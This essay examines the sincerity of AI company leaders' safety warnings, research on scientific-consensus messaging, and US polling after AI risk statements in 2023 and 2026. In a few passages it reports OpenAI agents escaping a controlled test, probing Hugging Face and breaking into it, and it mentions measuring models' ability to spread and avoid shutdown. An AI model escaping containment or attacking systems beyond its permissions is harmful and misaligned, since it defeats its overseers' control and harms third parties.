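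Support for a particular bill reveals more than support for regulation in general, because a bill has specific terms and might become law. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for models costing over $100 million to train. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The $100 million threshold would have exempted most start-ups, so the bill doesn't fit well with the theory that big companies want rules that drive out small ones. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a less demanding bill, SB 53, which became law, but endorsing it was easy because Anthropic already did most of what it required.

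Readers can also compare what leaders tell the public with what they tell officials in private. Musk wrote "Dario is right" in September. Within days, *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had each called the White House to oppose AI regulation, and that a proposed federal oversight body had then disappeared. Musk could consistently want companies to slow down without wanting this body to force them to. Still, he risked very little by agreeing publicly, and the phone call is probably a better guide to what he wanted the government to do.

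### Slowing down together

A company gives up less by promising to slow down if everyone else does than by slowing down alone. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his proposal more practical than slowing down alone, but a weaker signal that he believes his own warning.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini went further and called it collusion. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They also cite a July statement in which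 senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

These are allegations, and four people who agree in public have not necessarily made a deal. But a call for a joint slowdown may not be a statement against interest because, on the plaintiffs' theory, each company could spend less on competing without losing customers to the others. Senator Josh Hawley had the same suspicion when he said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption.

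The legal risk is real, and Amodei foresaw it, since he asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. But a court would punish an illegal agreement whether or not the people who made it feared AI, so taking that risk is only weak evidence that a leader is sincere.

Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety.

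### Meaning it and being right

Judging whether AI leaders are sincere mostly requires different evidence from judging whether they are right. The best evidence of sincerity would be what they say when they don't expect the public to hear it. Hedley's presentation is one example, and the lawsuit could produce others if the companies have to hand over internal messages. It would also help to see whether Amodei keeps issuing warnings when they push Anthropic's shares down, or backs a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI.

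However many such messages there were, they would not show that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. To show that, independent testers would have to measure how well current models can break into networks, spread and avoid shutdown, and publish the results, including the failures. Such tests would be useful whether or not AI leaders were sincere.

Alexander's point about Hinton and Bengio is also more relevant to whether the warning is accurate than to whether Amodei is sincere. A listener who believes the warning because people outside the companies share it could ignore what Amodei says and be no worse informed.

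## Does learning what experts in general think move people more?

Hinton and Bengio are two people, and LeCun disagrees with them, so a listener might do better to ask what AI researchers think as a group. Psychologists have studied how people respond to statements of how many experts agree on a point, which are called consensus messages. Most of this research is about climate change, where at least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are warming the planet.

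### From perceived agreement to policy

The best-known account of how consensus messages work is the gateway belief model. A person learns that more experts agree than they had thought, which makes them more confident that the claim is true and more worried about it. Both changes then make them more willing to support action. In this model the message affects policy support only through these earlier steps, so if an early step produces little change, support will change little too.

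*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experimental test, with 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Most then saw some version of the 97% message, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group did not. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

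| Average answer, from 0 to 100 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree | 67.0 | 79.7 | +12.7 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 73.1 | 77.0 | +3.9 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 64.0 | 68.0 | +4.0 |
| Worry | 62.8 | 67.3 | +4.5 |
| Support for public action | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |

Some of these changes may come from answering the same questions twice, so the researchers' statistical model gives a better estimate of the message's effect. Compared with the control group, the message raised estimates of agreement by 12.8 points. Each of those points went with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing and 0.15 points more belief that humans are the cause, or about 1.5 and 1.9 points in total. Worry rose by about 1.3 points. Multiplying the model's estimates through to its last step, support for action, gives an increase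 of about half a point on a 100-point scale.

Later research found the same pattern. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined 43 experiments, 33 on climate change, eight on genetically modified food and two on vaccination. A single message raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations but belief in the facts by only 0.12. Someone in the middle of the range would move above about 71% of the people who saw no message on perceived agreement, but above only about 55% on belief. In the few experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the effects were smaller, at 0.36 and 0.08, and the effect on belief could have been chance.

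Most of that research was American. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media. Telling them about the consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, belief that the climate is changing by 0.06, and belief that humans are the cause by 0.10. Support for public action rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants were mostly graduates and already thought, on average, that 85% of scientists agreed, so there was less misperception to correct than in the general population.

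*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) seems to contradict this last result. It combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages increase support for action through the steps of the model. Both findings could be right, because if the message adds only about half a point of support, a study that compares support in two groups can easily miss it.

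### Objections to the model

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how people's values affect their beliefs about risk, raised two early objections. The first was that years of publicity about the consensus had hardly changed what Americans thought scientists believed. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the campaigns had reached too few people, while misinformation had spread. Kahan's second objection was that people would reject experts whose conclusions clashed with their politics, so the message might even backfire. In the 2015 experiment, however, Republicans responded more than Democrats did. In the 27-country test, people who distrusted climate scientists also corrected their estimates more than others, probably because their first estimates were less accurate. Some studies have found that consensus messages annoy people who feel pushed into agreeing, but the 2022 meta-analysis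 found little sign that the messages backfire overall.

A more serious objection concerns the model's middle step, from perceived agreement to other beliefs. Researchers randomly assign the message, but not how much it changes each person's estimate of agreement. The people whose estimates rise most may simply be the readiest to change their minds about everything. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a 2024 paper on vaccination, reports an increase of about ten points in perceived agreement but no causal evidence that perceived agreement affects support for vaccination.

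Other vaccine research supports the model more. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a 2015 experiment in which a consensus message weakened belief in a link between vaccines and autism by 0.55 standard deviations and raised support for vaccines by 0.44. The control group had only 43 people, though, so the true effects could be much smaller. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic, where people became more likely to get vaccinated after learning how widely doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. This study is better evidence than survey answers because it measured what people did.

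Random assignment shows that the message changes beliefs a little, whether or not perceived agreement is the reason. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) suggests that people also use a consensus figure to judge how credible the scientists are, which may be another reason their beliefs change.

Some people may not see why agreement among scientists should count as evidence. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2021) taught Americans with false beliefs why a consensus is informative and how to recognise one, then gave them a news article that reported one. For genetically modified food, the lesson and article together corrected more false beliefs than the article alone. Adding the lesson may not have worked for climate change.

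### What AI experts agree on

Van Stekelenburg's meta-analysis counted agreement among experts as a consensus only if it was at least 82%. Agreement among AI researchers about timelines or catastrophe is far below that level.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on the long-term risks of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and in journals. It asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The researchers' timelines depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even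 chance of being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise that survey for asking researchers to put numbers on events that nobody can predict. Their own survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in the summer of 2024, included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% jobs and 5% hype.

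The 3% figure is compatible with the other survey, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But a newspaper could use either survey to suggest that the other is wrong.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found much the same ambiguity within a single survey of 111 experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Field describes one cluster of beliefs in which AI is a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and another in which it is an agent that will develop drives of its own. Only 27% of the experts thought existing methods could produce an AI better at scientific research than the best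 human scientists.

All these answers predate the advances of 2026, and researchers may have changed their minds since. The most recent large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 18 of these risks, the experts on average saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments add no new safeguards.

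That is an average across experts who disagree, though it sounds like a consensus message. "Catastrophe" also covers more than extinction, because a loss of over $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such events happen. When experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

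The same experts did agree about who should act. For most of the risks, they reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose AI have a high or primary responsibility, and they usually gave governments and regulators a similar share. An honest consensus message about AI could include this, though it wouldn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Many researchers and company heads also signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but signers could agree on that and still disagree about how likely extinction is.

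### How experts differ from the public

In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Both groups wanted more regulation.

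O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap in optimism. Only 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. But both groups chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers worked in 92 countries, so the comparison with Britain is rough. People who choose to build a technology are also likely to think well of it, so the gap may reflect more than public ignorance.

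*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another comparison, in which American voters considered AI's large-scale risks both more likely and more serious than experts did. If that is still true, telling people what experts think would often reassure them. Climate consensus messages make people more worried, because the public tends to be less worried about climate change than scientists are.

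### When people see disagreement

The 27-country test included a second message, which added that 88% of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis. It didn't increase worry or support for action more than the 97% message did. People had already guessed close to 88%, so they learned little from it. The researchers also suggest that 88% may have been too low to convince anyone. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Aklin and Urpelainen found that people supported environmental policy less when they read that 80% of scientists agreed than when they read 98%. If 80% agreement weakens a message about the environment, a message about AI that reported how divided researchers actually are would probably persuade few people.

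People can also come to believe that experts disagree when they hardly do. *A dangerous balancing act* defines false balance as treating two positions as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. In 2011 the BBC's governing body criticised the broadcaster for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change. The 2018 paper *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites evidence that giving sceptics disproportionate space in news reports lowers people's estimates of how much scientists agree.

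Researchers are divided on catastrophe, so a reporter who quotes both Hinton and LeCun isn't making this mistake. But quoting one person from each side still gives a poor picture of the field, because the median researcher in 2023 thought catastrophe was unlikely but possible, and neither man represents that view.

Opponents can cancel the effect of even a strong consensus message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a 2017 experiment, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. A misleading claim that thousands of scientists had signed a petition against the consensus, shown alone, lowered estimates by nine points. People who saw the consensus message and then the petition claim ended up almost where they began. Warning people in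 advance that some groups spread misleading claims preserved a third of the original gain, and explaining in detail what was wrong with the petition preserved two thirds.

That kind of warning works only if somebody can show that the opposing claim is misleading. President Trump's word "HOAX" may describe the risk from AI poorly, but nobody can refute it by citing 97% agreement among experts.

How people explain a disagreement among experts presumably also affects what they conclude from it. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists possible causes, including incompetence, personal interests, different methods, and a world too uncertain for anyone to be sure. Someone who thinks money explains the split over AI may dismiss experts they think it has influenced, while someone who blames uncertainty may decide that a confident company head can't know either.

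Both explanations have some support in Field's survey. On a five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while industry professionals averaged 3.6. Their jobs may have shaped their views, or they may have chosen those jobs because of their views. Only about ten of the experts were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme.

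### Consensus messages about AI

Two preregistered experiments in *Science Communication* come closest to repeating the climate research with AI as the topic. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that consensus messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree, which made them more hopeful and their beliefs more favourable. These changes in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. The effect came more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and more through hope among people who thought they can.

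This is evidence that the steps of the gateway model can apply to AI. But the effect on support is indirect, like the half point in the first climate test, so it doesn't show that the messages raised support by much overall. The subject was also "socially good" AI, which is easy to feel hopeful about, and a message that experts agree about a danger might work quite differently.

A small study tested whether telling people about expert opinion on AI risk changes their own estimates of it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short texts, and then gave an estimate again. One text argued that AI is risky because experts think so, and gave 5% as an example of the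 probability experts put on extinction.

The argument from expert opinion raised people's estimates less than any other. This surprised the researchers, because people who worry about AI cite expert opinion so often. A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The typical participant started out thinking there was an 11% chance of disaster, and the average was 24%, so hearing that experts say 5% would be a reason to worry less. If the 500 people in the main poll were split equally among the texts, only about 45 read this one, so its last place could also be partly luck.

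### Giving people the argument

The other arguments did only a little better. In the main poll, AI Impacts found that reading one raised people's estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. A fifth of the participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, while those about hostile or superior machines were less effective.

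One of the eleven texts was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. So people may tell a pollster that an argument is convincing without having changed their beliefs.

Counterarguments had a larger effect than the arguments did. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. AI Impacts dropped the objections from later rounds, and estimates in those rounds went up overall. The numbers are small, but the result resembles the climate experiment in which a petition cancelled the effect of the consensus message. A news story that quotes a warning and then a critic may leave readers no more worried than before.

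*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI with 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The messages most likely to mobilise people were about jobs and children. Someone can be convinced that AI might end humanity and still not be mobilised, because they don't see what they could do about it.

Experts may be no easier to persuade than anyone else, though the evidence is thin. Field had the 111 experts rate nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short texts. These were a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; a well-known essay on technological risk by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a magazine article that didn't mention the danger. With about 28 experts per text, only a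 very large difference would have stood out from chance, so the survey is better evidence of what experts already believed than of what persuades them.

Listening to a speaker for an hour may change people's views more than reading a paragraph. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. These people's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%.

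The audience was not typical. Their median answer before the talk was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although their question was slightly different and they were asked to assume that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The matched sample is missing about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. There was no control group, and the audience gave their second answers just after hearing the speaker argue for a high number. He was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing from broad ranges, so it moved by one range, and most people chose the same range both times.

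Audience members who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though a group this small shows little. The general pattern still makes sense, because people learn little from an argument they have already heard.

### Statements from a politician

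The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), was about jobs. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement in which a fictitious politician predicted that AI and automation would help the economy, harm it, or possibly do both, and promised policies to match. A control group read nothing.

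In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. It didn't change how likely they thought they were to lose their own job.

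The statements mostly weakened what people already believed. Optimists accounted for most of the rise in concern about job losses after a pessimistic or balanced statement, and only pessimists became less concerned after an optimistic one. None of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about three points less willing. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

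Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so even the immediate effects may be larger than those of a news story. The speaker was also invented, so the study can't show how much a real politician's name, or Sam Altman's, would have added to the effect.

### A figure, an argument and a speaker

None of these experiments featured the head of an AI company. The research on consensus figures is mostly about climate scientists, and the arguments in the AI Impacts polls had no named speaker. Soares is prominent and worried about AI, but he runs a nonprofit institute. These results still come closest to comparing the effects of hearing what experts think, reading an argument and listening to one person.

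| What people saw or heard | Evidence | Average change soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A consensus figure, mostly about climate | *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* | 0.12 standard deviations in belief |
| A short argument that AI is a danger to humanity | AI Impacts | about 1.3 points in estimated risk |
| An hour-long event with one speaker | Kestin and Soares | about 6 points in estimated risk |
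| An invented politician's warning about AI and jobs | Battiston and colleagues | 6.7 points in the share wanting politicians to act |

On similar questions, the Harvard audience's answers changed by 6 points and the AI Impacts participants' by 1.3. The speaker's prominence is one possible reason for the gap, but the event also lasted about an hour, included answers to people's objections and attracted an audience who wanted to be there. A quotation in a news story is much more like the short text. If it works through its content alone, it probably changes the average reader's estimate of extinction by a point or two. Beliefs about AI's everyday effects seem easier to change, judging by the 400-word article on risks that lowered people's ratings by 0.8 on a seven-point scale.

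The rise from 64% to about 71% after the politician's warning is roughly equivalent to 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for the effect of the 97% message on support for climate action. This doesn't show that one speaker persuades people more than a consensus does, because the politician also gave reasons and proposed policies, while the climate message was brief and stated a fact that many participants already knew. People's opinions about AI are also less settled than their opinions about climate change, so any message can change them more easily.

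A consensus figure would probably persuade people most on claims where AI experts agree, such as who is responsible for preventing harm. On the chance of catastrophe, the best-known expert figure is 5%, and many people already think the chance is higher. Amodei's warnings could therefore raise such a reader's estimate while the survey of researchers could lower it, and no experiment appears to have shown people both.

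## Has public opinion moved when AI leaders spoke?

In experiments, a short written warning raises people's estimate of the risk from AI by a point or two. Two warnings from AI leaders, in May 2023 and September 2026, reached far more people than any experiment. Pollsters were already asking Americans about AI before both warnings, so the answers to a few of their questions can show whether opinion changed. These answers may reflect AI leaders' own words, but nobody controlled who heard the warnings or what else was in the news.

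### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and executives. Because academics and company heads signed the same statement, polls can't show which signatories, if any, changed people's minds.

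Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, surveyed 2,444 American adults about AI risk on 14 April. In early June, it asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement. Roughly six in ten agreed and about a quarter disagreed, but many of those who agreed may have held that view before anyone signed the statement.

The pollster YouGov asked the same question before and after the statement. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults polled on 3 April were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. That three-point fall could be mostly chance, but the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, which is harder to explain by chance. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with the same wording, in which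 concern was lower still, at 36%.

Concern may have jumped in June 2023 and faded by November, and these readings would miss it. They do make a lasting rise unlikely.

British polling shows a larger change, but it is hard to attribute to the statement alone. YouGov (2023) reported a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named robots or AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, and mentioned the statement as background. The rise was measured from February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. In between, millions of people had used a chatbot for the first time, and Hinton had left Google to warn about AI.

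The same problem affects the best-known American series. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Whatever the cause, the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, while the concern about extinction did not last. When Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, the share saying it does fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. General unease about AI in everyday life, judgements about harm and fear of extinction seem to be separate attitudes, so a warning about one need not affect the others.

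### September 2026

The second episode began over the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its report on the attack in late August. In the second week of September, Coxon issued his warning as he resigned from Anthropic. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also called Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Within two days, President Trump had rejected a slowdown.

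Pollsters began surveying the public almost immediately. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of several polls. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the Politico poll, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
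|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | Is AI's effect on society positive or negative? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
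| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep going, or speed up? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

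Support for slowing or stopping was 55% in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll about a week later, but the difference is more likely to come from the wording than from a change in opinion. Quinnipiac's options for slowing and stopping both ended with "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to choose them and makes the interruption sound temporary. CBS's options included no such reason. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", while CBS asked about AI research and development in general.

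### Questions asked both before and after

Only a few pollsters had asked the same question earlier in the year, and they found no dramatic change. In late September, 53% of Quinnipiac University's sample expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Opinion had already soured by then, as Quinnipiac's March release described a growing number of people who saw more harm than good.

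In the most recent baseline, from Reuters/Ipsos, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the true change could be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise.

The effect of a quotation is usually hard to see because it is unclear whether anyone noticed it, but this poll offers some evidence. In September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If those people account for the entire three-point rise, the rise among them was about four points. Even the top of the range, seven points nationally, would mean only about ten points in that group. That is a limit on the net effect of everything that happened that month,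 and it applies to a question about society, not survival.

The Economist/YouGov figures for May and October, both 71%, aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. YouGov (2026) reports that in May 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it too slow, which leaves nobody undecided. In October 7% said they didn't know, and leaving them out raises that month's figure to about 76%. The October sample also included only registered voters. So opinion may have moved by as much as five points or not at all.

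In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings and connected the growing worry to them in its introduction. Pew's latest survey is from June 2026, before the September episode. Any change in its next survey will also reflect other events in the following months.

The changes may have been small partly because most people were already worried. YouGov found in December 2025 that 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In a survey of 2,000 Americans a few months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. A person who already thinks AI is dangerous will give the pollster the same answer after reading Amodei's essay, even if the essay makes them more worried.

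Opinion about jobs has changed more clearly. Gallup found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, after dipping slightly the year before. Pew Research Center recorded a rise from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The timing fits Amodei's May 2025 forecast about entry-level office work. Gallup's biggest increase, from 62% to 75%, was among people aged 18 to 29, which also fits. But people that age were looking for entry-level jobs and using AI to do their coursework, so they could have come to expect job losses without hearing Amodei's forecast. The share also rose by nine points among people aged 45 to 59, few of whom hold entry-level jobs.

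### One change and several causes

Even if the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real, the essay's effect can't be isolated from it. The rise would combine at least four effects: the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, the essay with its endorsements, and Trump's reply. The first three presumably made people more worried, and the fourth may have reassured some. The essay could have added all three points while the other events had no effect, or the attack could have added five points and the essay one while Trump's reply took away three.

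Earlier polls don't separate the effect of the statements from the effect of the attack either. The August baseline may already include part of the reaction to the attack, which would make the statements a likelier cause of the later rise, but new reports about the attack kept appearing. On 16 September, while CBS was interviewing people, The Express Tribune carried a story that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack.

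The effect of the leaders' words also depended on the attack. Without it, Amodei's warning might have sounded like science fiction. In that case, the warning may have no separate effect to find, because people believed it in light of the attack and used it to understand what had happened.

A pollster could have learned more by interviewing the same people in late August and mid-September and asking which of these stories they had heard. But people who read about Amodei's essay would still differ from people who didn't, most obviously in how much news they read.

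### Why Democrats and Republicans moved apart

In the September polls, opinion differed more between parties than between dates. In the CBS poll, 55% of Americans wanted companies to slow down or stop, with 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans holding that view. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, explains how such gaps arise. In his account, most people have no settled view on most subjects. They pick up messages from politicians, journalists and experts, accept some of them, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind.

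A message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it and then accept it. People who follow the news are more likely to receive it. People are less likely to accept it if they know that it conflicts with their own side's position, and they can know that only if they have also heard where their side stands. The most attentive members of both parties therefore move furthest in the same direction when prominent people agree, and furthest apart when prominent people disagree along party lines.

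The table applies this, with invented numbers, to a warning from AI leaders that a Republican president has rejected. Each persuaded share is the chance of hearing the warning multiplied by the chance of accepting it.

| How closely the person follows the news | Chance of hearing the warning | Chance a Democrat accepts it | Chance a Republican accepts it | Democrats persuaded | Republicans persuaded |
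|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% | 9% |
| Somewhat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 24% | 15% |
| Closely | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 36% | 9% |

Nearly all Republicans who follow the news closely hear the warning, but they also hear Trump dismiss it. Those who hardly follow the news would be easier to persuade, but few of them hear the warning. Republicans who follow the news moderately are therefore the most likely to change their minds. If Trump had said nothing and Republicans accepted the warning as readily as Democrats, the last column would match the one beside it.

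Trump did give a strong cue. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blaming "negative forces" for bringing the subject up. Democrats gave the opposite cue. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen saying that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules.

But the parties had begun to differ before September.

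| Poll | Concern | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| Fox News, January 2026 | use of AI is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
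| Politico, 13–15 September | developers should pause | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| CBS News, 16–18 September | companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 |

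A few years earlier, Pew's polls showed the opposite gap, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. That gap had closed by June 2025 because the Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 46% to 51%. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies online, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. By early 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans by about ten points. YouGov's March figure also shows this, although its question named no particular technology. The Trump administration had opposed regulating AI for some time, so Republicans could already have known their side's position before September. John Gerzema, head of the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) in May that AI firms had "all shifted to the right", with Anthropic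 as the exception.

After Trump's remarks, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was usually over 20 points. The best comparison is between the two Economist/YouGov polls on pace, in which the gap grew from 9 points in May to 23 in October. The sampling error on that change is around ten points, so some of the growth is probably real. The polls' different answer options don't account for the growth. If 7% of each party had been unsure in October, excluding them would put Democrats at 88% and Republicans at 63%, a slightly wider gap.

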